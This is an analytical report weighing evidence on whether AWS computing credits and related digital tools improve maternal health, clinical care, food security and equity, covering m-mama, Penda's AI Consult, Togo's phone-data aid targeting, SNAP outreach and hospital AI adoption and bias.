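AWS reports that m-mama has helped reduce maternal deaths in Tanzania by 15%, citing a study by the country's National Institute for Medical Research. Vodafone Foundation (2025) gives the same figure and describes the study as national. If the figure is right, m-mama has done far more for patients' health than any trial has shown for PROMPTS or AI Consult. But neither AWS nor the foundation explains how the institute separated m-mama's effect from that of other changes in Tanzania.

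Earlier claims were larger. Vodafone (2022) put the reduction at 38%. Munishi, Mateshi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Community-based transport system in Shinyanga, Tanzania* that recorded maternal deaths fell 75%, from 60 in 2015 to 15 in 2021, in the Shinyanga region, where the government piloted the service. Pilots often do better than national programs because they get more money and attention, so a smaller effect across the country would not be surprising.

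Another problem with the Shinyanga figures is that the count of 60 maternal deaths was probably incomplete, perhaps covering only certain hospitals. The region has about 92,300 births a year, so 60 deaths would mean 65 per 100,000 births, which would already have met the United Nations target for 2030 of fewer than 70. *Abstracts of the 9th Tanzania Health Summit* (2023) gives a rate of 578 for Tanzania as a whole, and at that rate Shinyanga would have about 530 maternal deaths a year. If the count was incomplete, a change in who was counting could look like a change in deaths.

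Transport was also only one part of the pilot. Vodafone's *Reducing maternal deaths by connecting women to emergency care* describes training health workers and renovating buildings, and Munishi and colleagues add community groups that encouraged women to seek care. Any of these could have saved lives. Most of the period came before the move to AWS, so the hosting can't explain much of the decline.

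A study of a program in Ghana is more informative because it had a comparison area. The systematic review *Emergency Transportation Interventions for Reducing Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes* describes the program, which provided three-wheeled motorcycles as ambulances and gave phones to health workers and drivers. Maternal deaths fell from 618 to 201 per 100,000 births where the program ran, and from 326 to 261 in the comparison area.

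That is a large difference, although the program area had more room to improve because it started out much worse. The study also found no clear increase in hospital births or cesarean sections, both of which would be expected to rise if faster transport were saving many women in labor. Referrals to district hospitals did rise, by more than 12 patients a month. The study makes it more believable that emergency transport prevents deaths, but it can't confirm the size of m-mama's effect.

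AWS reports no change in deaths for Lesotho. It also cites Vodafone Foundation's estimate that m-mama provided transport for more than 6,500 "lifesaving events," without saying how the foundation decided which patients would otherwise have died.

### Software for community health workers and sick children

Community health workers visit families at home, often in places with no clinic nearby. AWS credits support Medic, a nonprofit that maintains the Community Health Toolkit, free software that these workers use to track pregnancies and refer at-risk patients. AWS reports that 182,000 workers in 24 countries use software built with the toolkit and that Medic has "facilitated more than 263 million moments of care." The 263 million figure counts contacts, as does the Health Equity Initiative's figure of 109 million people reached.

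Strong evidence supports a similar kind of tool for use in clinics. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial at 40 primary care facilities in Tanzania. Clinicians at half of the facilities used a tablet app that guided them through examining a sick child and recommended a treatment. The app followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model, and AWS didn't fund the trial.

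Clinicians with the app prescribed antibiotics at about 23% of visits, compared with 70% at the other facilities. Treatment failed for slightly under 4% of children in both groups. The app didn't improve children's health, but it greatly reduced unnecessary antibiotic use, which should slow the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

This is a much bigger change in care than AI Consult achieved, and it came from simpler software. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Tanzanian app focused on antibiotics, while AI Consult is meant to catch any kind of mistake. The app also came with extra diagnostic tests, training and regular feedback to clinicians. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a project needs a language model.

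Penda had a similar experience before AI Consult, when it used a simple system of reminders for common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that within a year, over 90% of care followed national guidelines, compared with a national baseline of 40%. Penda made other improvements at the same time, so the reminders alone can't explain the result. They also covered only a few conditions, so Penda wanted something broader.

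### Staff, referrals and the cost of computing

Penda's first study offers the best evidence on how much staff support matters, because the clinics had the tool for a month before managers began promoting it. In that month, treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and it showed all clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. Over the next seven weeks, treatment errors were 13% lower in the AI group.

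Coaching may not explain the whole increase. During the first month, Penda also fixed a fault that had made the advice arrive too late to be useful, and clinicians had time to get used to the tool. Clinicians did use the tool differently, though. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software ran but clinicians couldn't see its warnings.

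An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen came to a Penda clinic early in the study, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The child died. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, which weren't appearing reliably at that point.

The second trial shows that heavy promotion isn't always necessary. Penda added no special incentives that time, and reviewers still rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher. But Penda already had digital records, regular audits and a technical team, and its clinicians were familiar with the tool. A rural clinic starting from paper records would probably need much more help.

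The transport service depends even more on people. Dispatchers need three days of training, drivers must be willing to drive at night, and the hospital must have someone who can perform a cesarean section when the woman arrives. The trips also need continued funding, and the gradual handover to the government in Shinyanga is more promising than a credit that runs out. The program there paid 80% of transport costs in 2019 and half in 2020, and the government took over the full cost in January 2021.

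Few studies report how much of the cost was computing, and the available figures cover different things.

| Tool | Reported cost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | 74 cents per woman | Messages, technology, enrollment and work with county governments |
| AI Consult, second trial | 4 cents per patient | The language model only |
| m-mama in Shinyanga | $170 per referral | Ambulances and local drivers, but not dispatcher training |

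AI Consult's model cost about 4 cents per patient, roughly 1% of the average $3.71 that patients in the AI group spent on antibiotics alone. Agweyu and colleagues found that antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower with AI after adjustment, more than enough to cover the model. That analysis was unplanned, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building the software and supporting its users.

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the model would cost around $16,000 a year if every clinician used it. At the same price on AWS, an average award from the earlier health program, about $149,000, would cover more than nine years of use, but Penda would use only about $32,000 before the credits expired.

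For m-mama, each referral cost $472 by ambulance and about $40 by local driver. The gap exaggerates the savings from using drivers, because an ambulance costs money even when parked. In one busy town where ambulances handled most trips, an ambulance trip cost only about $85. A $40 driver referral still costs a thousand times as much as the model's advice to a Penda clinician, and nearly all of that money goes to drivers. $149,000 in cash would pay for about 3,700 driver trips, over five times as many as the region's drivers made that year.

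Computing would also be a tiny part of the cost of research that could settle whether AI Consult improves health. The model would cost less than $3,000 in a trial with 139,000 patients, half of them in the AI group. Most of the budget would go to the staff who enroll patients, phone them two weeks later and review what went wrong.

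## Studies of food programs and of the software that supports them

Computing is usually a small part of the cost of a food program, as it is with m-mama's taxi rides. Credits can pay to run a food bank's software, but somebody still has to buy or donate the food.

### How many people are food insecure

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) counts a household as food insecure if, at some time in the year, a lack of money or other resources left it without enough food for all its members or unsure of getting enough. *Food Security in the U.S.*, from USDA's Economic Research Service, divides these households into two groups. Those with low food security mostly avoid eating less, for example by eating a narrower range of foods or going to a food pantry. In those with very low food security, at least one person has to eat less at times.

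USDA's food insecurity figures come from a survey each December that asks one adult per household about experiences such as cutting the size of meals because money was short. The more problems the adult reports, the worse the household's rating. Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Household Food Security in the United States in 2024* that 13.7% of households, or 18.3 million, were food insecure, including the 5.4% of households with very low food security.

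That is the latest official US figure, and there may not be another for some time. USDA (2025) ended the series in September 2025, calling the reports "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous." According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes recent cuts to food benefits, USDA also canceled data collection for 2025. US food charities can still ask their clients the standard questions, but they can't compare the answers with a current national figure.

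United Nations agencies ask people around the world similar questions. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) reports that about 2.1 billion people, or 25.8% of the world's population, were moderately or severely food insecure in 2025. The share was 28.7% in 2020, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. In Africa, the share is still 56.6%. The agencies estimate that hunger, a narrower measure, affected 645 million people.

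### From a credit to a meal

Software can help feed people by finding those who need help, enrolling them in a program that is already funded, forecasting demand, or directing surplus food to people who can use it. For example, students at the University of California, Berkeley, designed Bear Appétit, an app that AWS has featured on its blog, to let students anonymously give spare meals on their dining plans to others. The app can do this cheaply because somebody has already paid for the meals.

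Computing credits are therefore most useful where food or money for food is available but isn't reaching the right people. Where there is no food budget, better software mostly helps programs identify more accurately who needs food, but they still can't provide it.

### Finding poor households in Togo

The best-studied example of finding people in need comes from Togo, in West Africa, where the government started a cash program called Novissi during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government wanted to extend the program to the rural poor but had no list of household incomes. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government choose recipients.

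The researchers first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed thousands of phone users about their living conditions and matched the answers to each person's phone records, such as when and where they made calls. They trained a machine-learning model to identify which patterns of phone use went with poverty, then used it to estimate the poverty of subscribers who hadn't taken the survey.

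The program had enough money for 29% of people in those cantons, so the researchers tested how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss. They also simulated a national program, for which they had better survey data.

| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest missed, rural program | Poorest missed, simulated national program |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
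| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| People in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, the program's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Survey of household characteristics (proxy means test) | No data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

In the rural program, the phone method beat every alternative available to the government at the time, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. It wrongly left out 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by area did, and the study's range applies only to that comparison. GiveDirectly's *Five things we’ve learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025), an account by the charity that helped run the program, loosely describes the method as 4–21% more accurate than the others available.

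Much of the money that did not reach the poorest 29% probably still went to poor people, because more than half of Togo's population lived below the international poverty line.

A proxy means test, which estimates a household's living standard from questions on topics such as assets and schooling, would have done much better. But it requires interviewing every household, and Togo had neither the time nor the money for that during the pandemic. The 37% figure is also a best case, because such tests get less accurate as their data age.

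Models that use phone data also become less accurate as they age. When the model or the data were about 18 months old, the share of aid going to the intended people fell by 10–14%, which removed most of the advantage over choosing recipients by area. A charity with a two-year credit would probably need to pay for a second survey before the credit ran out.

### Whether the cash improved food security

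*Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary from the randomized-trial research center J-PAL, describes a test of the payments themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 27,673 eligible people to start receiving monthly payments immediately and 21,410 to receive the same total later. Women got about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months.

Small cash payments raised food security by 0.064 standard deviations, a small gain that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. This is the effect of the cash, not of the algorithm that chose who received it. The researchers tried to measure the gain from phone data alone, which would have been much cheaper than a survey, but the results were unreliable.

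*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, a later study (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. It compared predictions from phone data with survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation was 0.20 to 0.59 for household assets but only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Even at 0.17, the predictions account for only about 3% of the differences in food security between people. Phone data can help find people who have been poor for years, but they are nearly useless for finding people who are short of food this month.

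### What has followed since 2025

J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, reached 12,800 low-income households during the lean season before the harvest. Digital targeting cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half and lowered operating costs by 40%. GiveDirectly also ran a program in Malawi that enrolled 35% of recipients through phone data and the rest in person. The program cost half as much per additional person as enrolling everyone in person.

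Speed depends on having the system ready. GiveDirectly says setting one up takes 6 to 18 months, compared with 4 to 6 months for its ordinary cash programs, because phone companies and regulators have to agree to share data. An organization starting from nothing could use up 18 months of a two-year credit period before paying anyone.

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) used data from Bangladesh and Togo to work out when phone data is worth using to choose who receives aid. Surveys were more accurate, but phone data did more good per dollar when a program had little money for each household it had to screen. They estimate that phone targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programs. The choice depends much more on the cost of interviews than on the cost of computing.

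### Enrolling people in food benefits

The U.S. government already pays for a great deal of food through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps. Many people who qualify don't apply, especially older people. In 2012, 42% of eligible older people were enrolled, compared with 83% of everyone eligible.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2018), in *Take-up and Targeting*, tested two ways to raise that share. Working with the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust, they used Pennsylvania's records to find about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, but not on SNAP. They randomly divided them into three equal groups:

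- One group got no special contact, and 6% enrolled within nine months.
- Another got a letter and usually a reminder postcard with a state phone number to call, and 11% enrolled.
- The last group got nearly the same mailing but with a number for Benefits Data Trust, whose staff filled out the application and helped collect documents. In that group, 18% enrolled.

The letters alone cost about $20 for each additional person enrolled, and letters with help cost about $60. Adding the help enrolled seven more people per 100, at a cost of roughly $90 each on those figures. SNAP benefits for older people averaged about $1,500 a year, so even letters with help cost far less than the benefits people received, although taxpayers paid for those benefits.

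The people who enrolled because of the outreach were less needy than those who enrolled without it. They qualified for smaller benefits and had been less sick, and they were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. A program aimed at health equity should therefore check both how many people respond to its messages and who they are.

The trial is good evidence for the inexpensive part of the work, which was matching two government databases and writing to the people on the list. It is much less certain that software can also replace the staff on the phone. An AI agent could take an applicant through the questions at any hour, but the trial tested human helpers, and a wrong answer about eligibility could cause someone to lose a year of benefits.

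So far, researchers have mostly tested AI as an aid to caseworkers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave nonprofit caseworkers difficult questions about benefits. Those without a chatbot's suggestions answered 49% correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average in a randomized trial, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. If that is a relative increase from about 49%, caseworkers with the chatbot still got around three in ten answers wrong. Caseworkers also used the chatbot less as a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles went on.

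Text messages are cheaper still, but the evidence for them is mixed. The Maryland Department of Human Services credits a 2025 text campaign to 170,700 households with more than 2,700 new SNAP enrollments, or about 1.6% of the households. Some of those households would probably have enrolled anyway, since 6% of older people in Pennsylvania did so without prompting. In a pilot randomized trial with 916 households in Arizona, texts did not raise enrollment in WIC, the food program for pregnant women and young children.

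Enrollment tools also can't help people who no longer qualify. PBS News' *More than 1.2 million children have lost SNAP benefits since last July* (2026) reports that experts doubt the need for food assistance has fallen. Software might help some of these families complete paperwork they missed, but it can't replace benefits that Congress has cut.

### Matching surplus food to food banks

In 2005, Feeding America, the largest network of American food banks, changed how it distributes donated food. Until then, a food bank waited its turn and was offered whatever truckload came next, even if its shelves were full of the same thing. Under the new system, food banks bid for truckloads online with an internal currency, and those serving more poor people receive more currency. A food bank with plenty of vegetables can save its currency for cereal.

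The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, later estimated in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022) that it raised the value of the food to the food banks by about a fifth. That is a large gain for a system that used a website and auction rules, without AI. The estimate is based on how much food banks wanted the food they received, and doesn't show how many families stopped skipping meals.

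Machine learning may help with local food deliveries. Ryan Shi, Leah Lizarondo and Fei Fang (2021) worked with a Pittsburgh-area service whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and take it to charities. Their model predicted which volunteers were most likely to accept each trip, so that the app could notify only them. In a test on past trips, the model's list included the volunteer who had taken the trip 73% of the time, compared with 44% under the service's earlier method. The researchers hadn't yet shown that the model increased the amount of food delivered. Any increase would depend partly on how often trips had gone unclaimed before.

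### Food as medicine

Some health systems now prescribe food to patients whose illness depends partly on diet. In *Effect of an Intensive Food-as-Medicine Program on Health and Health Care Use*, Joseph Doyle, Marcella Alsan and colleagues (2023) tested an unusually generous program in a randomized trial of 465 food-insecure adults with type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled blood sugar. The program gave patients enough healthy groceries for ten meals a week for their whole household, along with dietitian visits, health coaching and diabetes education.

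After six months, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months, had fallen substantially in both groups, by 1.5 percentage points in the program group and 1.3 points in the comparison group, which got usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.1 of a point, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 lower with the program to 0.25 higher, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Without a comparison group, the program would have looked very successful. Patients joined when their blood sugar was especially high, and many such patients improve over the following months because they change medicines or simply return to their usual level. An awardee's report on a food app for people with diabetes could easily make the app look successful for the same reason.

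The program led patients to see dietitians more often, and more of them said their diet had improved. The trial did not test whether free groceries relieve hunger, and relieving hunger is a good reason to provide them even if blood sugar doesn't change.

A more recent trial, by Stephen Juraschek and colleagues (2025), was more encouraging. It studied 180 Black adults with raised blood pressure in parts of the Boston area with few grocery stores. For three months, half received home deliveries of low-sodium groceries chosen with a dietitian, while the others received $500 every four weeks to shop for themselves. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell about three points more in the delivery group, but the advantage faded after the deliveries stopped.

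This is a rare case in which a gift in kind did better than cash, at least for the outcome the donor cared about, but the gift was food and a dietitian's time rather than computing.

A 2025 American Heart Association review of 14 US randomized trials found that food-as-medicine programs often improved diets and food security but had inconsistent effects on measures such as blood sugar and blood pressure. Software that makes these programs cheaper to run could still help by letting the same budget feed more people.

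### AWS's earlier food projects

In 2025, before the new pledge, AWS ran the Cloud to Table Initiative, an invitation-only program that offered charities, companies and governments up to $150,000 each in credits for food projects. AWS listed five kinds of eligible project: precision farming, supply-chain tracing, waste reduction, online food marketplaces and tools against malnutrition. The application requirements were much the same as those for AWS's education credits.

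Only some of this work would reach food-insecure households directly. Precision farming might eventually lower prices, but large farms could keep the savings. The case for work on distribution is stronger, because processing, transport, wholesale and other steps after the farm account for 70% to 75% of what shoppers pay, according to UN News.

The program's application page gives no results. AWS should have some, since it required recipients to answer two surveys on their projects' reach and impact. A count of people reached would be of limited use, for the same reasons as the health program's figure of 109 million. The number of recipients' clients who were food insecure before and after the project, measured with the standard questions, would be more informative, especially alongside the same figures for similar people the project didn't serve.

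## Who digital health tools reach and who they miss

A tool can improve a population's average health and still leave its poorest members further behind. AWS aims its new program at underserved communities, so it matters both who uses the tools and how well they work.

### Better on average, with a wider gap

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people with high blood pressure, one better off than the other. Treatment controls the condition for 60% of the better-off group and 40% of the worse-off group. A new app raises that share by 20 percentage points among its users in both groups. But 80% of the better-off group use it, compared with 30% of the worse-off group, where fewer people own a smartphone.

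Averaged across each whole group, the gain is 16 points for the better-off group (80% of 20) and 6 points for the worse-off group (30% of 20). The table also shows a clinic service that works equally well for its users but is used by 30% of the better-off group and 60% of the worse-off group.

| Blood pressure under control | Better off | Worse off | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
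| With the app | 76% | 46% | 61% | 30 points |
| With the clinic service | 66% | 52% | 59% | 14 points |

The app improves the average by two points more than the clinic service and harms nobody, but it widens the gap by half. The clinic service narrows the gap, so a donor who cares about health equity has good reason to prefer it, though the worse-off group still does better with the app than with nothing.

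Whether a gap appears to have grown or narrowed can also depend on how it is measured. If the app had lifted the worse-off group by 12 points instead of 6, the gap would still have grown, to 24 points. But the ratio of the better-off group's rate to the other group's would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.46, so an awardee could truthfully report that the relative gap had narrowed. Awardees can avoid this problem by publishing both groups' rates from before and after.

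Use of real services has also been uneven, as it was with the app. Lauren Eberly and colleagues (2020) studied patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system in early 2020, when the pandemic moved many doctors' visits online. Among patients who had a remote visit, those from lower-income areas were less likely to have it by video rather than by phone. The study does not establish whether patients who used the phone got worse care.

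### Who is online and who has a phone

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, which leaves 2 billion offline (ITU, 2026). In the worldwide averages, internet use differs far more by country income than by urban or rural location or by gender. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, compared with 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas, and 79% among men and 74% among women.

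These disadvantages combine in ways the averages don't show. In sub-Saharan Africa, women are 34% less likely than men to use mobile internet in rural areas and 21% less likely in cities, according to ITWeb.

The GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies, counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device. By that stricter measure, GSMA (2026) estimates that 3.4 billion people aren't connected, over 90% of whom live within reach of a mobile broadband network. A woman who borrows her husband's phone could be online by the ITU's count but not by the GSMA's. The stricter count is often more useful for health services, because she may not want him to read messages about contraception or HIV.

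In low- and middle-income countries, 74% of men and 65% of women use mobile internet, and 73% of men and 64% of women own a smartphone, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*. GSMA (2025) found that rural adults in these countries were 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet. The gender figures come from about 16,000 interviews in 14 countries, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), so totals for all low- and middle-income countries probably involve a lot of estimation.

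Africa has the widest gap between mobile internet coverage and use. Networks reach 92% of the population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that 24% of the population owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56% worldwide.

Price explains much of this. At the end of 2025, according to the GSMA, the cheapest kind of internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. The GSMA expects these percentages to rise sharply because AI data centers are driving up the price of memory chips. Memory prices more than doubled in about six months to early 2026, then rose another 80–90% in the second quarter. The growth of AI, including Amazon's own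 data centers, is thus raising the price of the phones poor people would need to use it. Women also name literacy and digital skills as barriers, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), and cheaper phones wouldn't remove those.

An awardee can avoid part of the problem through its choice of technology. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a review published in 2026, cites a survey of adults in 34 African countries between 2019 and 2021. About 84% owned a mobile phone, but only 45% could get online with it. That second share was 13% among people with no formal schooling and 85% among those who had studied beyond secondary school. Text messages, which PROMPTS uses, could therefore reach nearly twice as many adults as an app, provided the recipients can read.

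Automated voice calls would also reach people who can't read, which is a point in favor of the agentic services AWS is promoting. But even calls to basic phones would miss many people. ITU estimates that only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

### AI in well-funded and poorly funded hospitals

Patients don't need a phone to benefit from software that their clinicians use. They do need a hospital or clinic that has it.

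Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), writing in *Health Affairs*, used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to study predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient getting worse or missing an appointment. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, which means checking whether they work as well for some groups of patients as for others.

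The 44% counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias, according to a brief on the same survey by ONC, the US government's health IT office. Another 29% tested some or a few. By 2024, the share that tested all or most had risen to 57%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test them. A small rural hospital usually buys a model developed on other hospitals' patients, so it has more need of a local test but fewer people who could run one. Nong and colleagues suggest that cost, technical capacity and weak incentives may all contribute, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

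Use of predictive models grew among all kinds of hospitals between 2023 and 2024, but the gaps between them barely changed. ONC reports that use rose from 81% to 86% in hospitals in a larger system and from 31% to 37% in independent ones. The gap between rural and urban hospitals shrank from 29 percentage points to 25. For critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, the gap with other hospitals grew from 28 points to 30.

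*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) has the newest national figures. Based on answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025, it reports that 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text. The table gives the difference in use, in percentage points, adjusted for other characteristics such as size and ownership.

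| Kind of hospital | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a hospital system | 24.4 higher | 16.3 higher |
| Uses Epic, the leading patient record software | 21.0 higher | 20.2 higher |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | 12.9 higher | 10.6 higher |
| In the most deprived fifth of areas | 6.0 lower | 5.5 lower |
| Critical access hospital | 8.2 lower | No clear difference |

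Money matters, then, but belonging to a hospital system and having the right health record software matter more. This limits what cloud credits can do, because they can't pay for an Epic license or give a hospital a parent company with its own IT department.

Generative AI may be spreading somewhat more evenly. Richwine and colleagues note that gaps in its use tend to be smaller, and suggest that hospitals see it as less risky and less dependent on tidy data. But their tests showed that most of the differences between the two columns could be due to chance. The main use of generative AI, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from recordings of visits. This may save clinicians time, but a hospital without it isn't necessarily giving patients worse care.

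A year earlier, 39% of system hospitals and 16% of independent ones had generative AI built into their patient records, as did 36% of urban hospitals and 25% of rural ones, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). But among hospitals with similar record software and experience with predictive AI, neither independence nor a rural location made a clear difference to whether a hospital had generative AI or planned to get it within a year. Rural hospitals may lag mainly because they have different software and less experience with predictive AI.

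These surveys can't establish what causes the gaps. A high margin may help a hospital pay for AI, but good management could produce both the margin and the AI use, and AI that automates billing could raise the margin. About half of hospitals didn't respond each year. The researchers weighted the results to allow for this, but they could adjust only for known characteristics such as size. The surveys therefore don't show that an independent hospital given $150,000 in credits would start to use AI the way members of large systems do.

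### What health workers name as obstacles

The African review describes a study in Cameroon in which health workers most often reported unreliable power, repeated technical failures and lack of training as barriers. Power failures and limited bandwidth also affected mTrac, a national health reporting system in Uganda.

Sudan is an extreme case because of the war. In *Artificial intelligence for surgical care in war-torn sudan*, a survey with interviews, 88% of respondents named limited infrastructure as a barrier to AI, 79% named lack of training, and 72% named financial constraints. A surgeon at a public hospital described four or five power cuts a day. Still, 75% of respondents were interested in training.

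Other research gives a similar picture:

- *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, an interview study on maternal and reproductive health in sub-Saharan Africa, found concern that poor internet access and electricity would keep projects from lasting. Some participants also feared that people would use AI incorrectly and endanger their health.
- In Jordanian hospitals, the main difficulties with software that advises clinicians were lack of training and then lack of technical support, according to *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*. The same review adds that collecting and labeling data takes time that busy staff may not have.
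- In *Global Adoption, Promotion, Impact, and Deployment of AI in Patient Care*, a survey of 402 people in several countries, poor knowledge of AI and fear of losing jobs ranked above the cost of acquiring it. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so the ranking may not hold more widely.

Poor knowledge and fear of job loss also ranked first in *Healthcare Providers’ Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Adoption*, a small US survey, so a shortage of training isn't limited to poor countries.

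On this evidence, computing cost ranks below staff skills, electricity and connectivity as a barrier. Few of these studies compare it with data problems, so its rank against those is less clear. Money in general ranks fairly high in Sudan, but respondents there were thinking of devices, software licenses and internet access. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* also calls financing a structural constraint. No survey here measures cloud costs separately, so computing could be a larger part of the money problem than the rankings suggest.

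AWS's awardees gave a different answer, with 60% putting hosting and computing costs first. Both answers may be right, because the surveys covered different people. Awardees include the organizations that build and host software, and they pay the cloud bill. A nurse who uses the software never sees that bill but does notice power cuts. Credits can therefore remove a real obstacle for the builder while leaving most of the clinic's obstacles in place.

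American clinics for poor patients have a milder version of the same problem. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* lists costs well beyond the software license, including cybersecurity, staff training and continued monitoring, and argues that rural clinics and clinics with many Medicaid patients often can't afford them.

### How a model can disadvantage a group

Even in a clinic with power, trained staff and a good connection, the software may work less well for some patients than for others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the best-known past case, a commercial score that a large US hospital used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses.

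The score, which didn't use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the plausible assumption that sicker people need more expensive care. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The software treated this lower spending as a sign of better health.

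A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 18% to 47%.

A test of accuracy would have missed the problem, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The bias arose because the score predicted costs, while the hospital wanted to know about illness. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. Hospitals therefore need to test for bias as well as accuracy, but fewer of them test for bias.

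The same mistake is easy to make with the kinds of software AWS wants to support. A model that gives appointments to the patients most likely to attend would pass over people who missed earlier visits because they had no transport.

Language models can make a different kind of error, because they learn from text that reflects how people have treated different groups. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only how the patient was described, for example by income, race or housing. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as physicians would consider necessary. No real patients received this advice, so the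 study doesn't measure harm.

Language is another source of inequality. Tuka Alhanai and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, had people translate medical exam questions into eight African languages with over 160 million speakers in total, including Amharic, Igbo and Shona. Leading AI models did worse in these languages than in English. Extra training in a language improved scores by 5.6% on average but didn't close the gap.

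The models in both studies are now old, and current ones probably do better. Exam questions are also tidier than the messages patients send, which may mix two languages and contain misspellings. A charity that wants to offer a chatbot in Shona would have to test it on real questions in Shona, with clinicians who speak the language.

### Going without AI

However, withholding AI from poor communities can also widen the gap. Nong and colleagues write, in a passage quoted by Fierce Healthcare, that US hospitals serving marginalized patients "might not be able to access AI benefits at the same rate." In the blood pressure example, the gap would be 36 points if only the better-off group got the app, compared with 30 points when some of the worse-off group use it too.

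A flawed tool may also be better than what a rural patient would otherwise get, which might be a months-long wait for a specialist or no specialist at all. *The use of artificial intelligence based modelling techniques*, a review of infectious disease research in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that mobile and cloud tools can bypass weak local infrastructure. A clinic that uses the cloud doesn't need its own servers, though it still needs a charged device and usually a connection.

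The reply depends on the tool being useful. A community loses nothing by going without software that doesn't help, and the Penda Health trials haven't yet shown that language-model advice improves patients' health. Screening for diabetic eye disease is a stronger case, because the AI replaces an appointment that many patients never get to. A camera in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the retina, and software checks the picture for damage on the spot.

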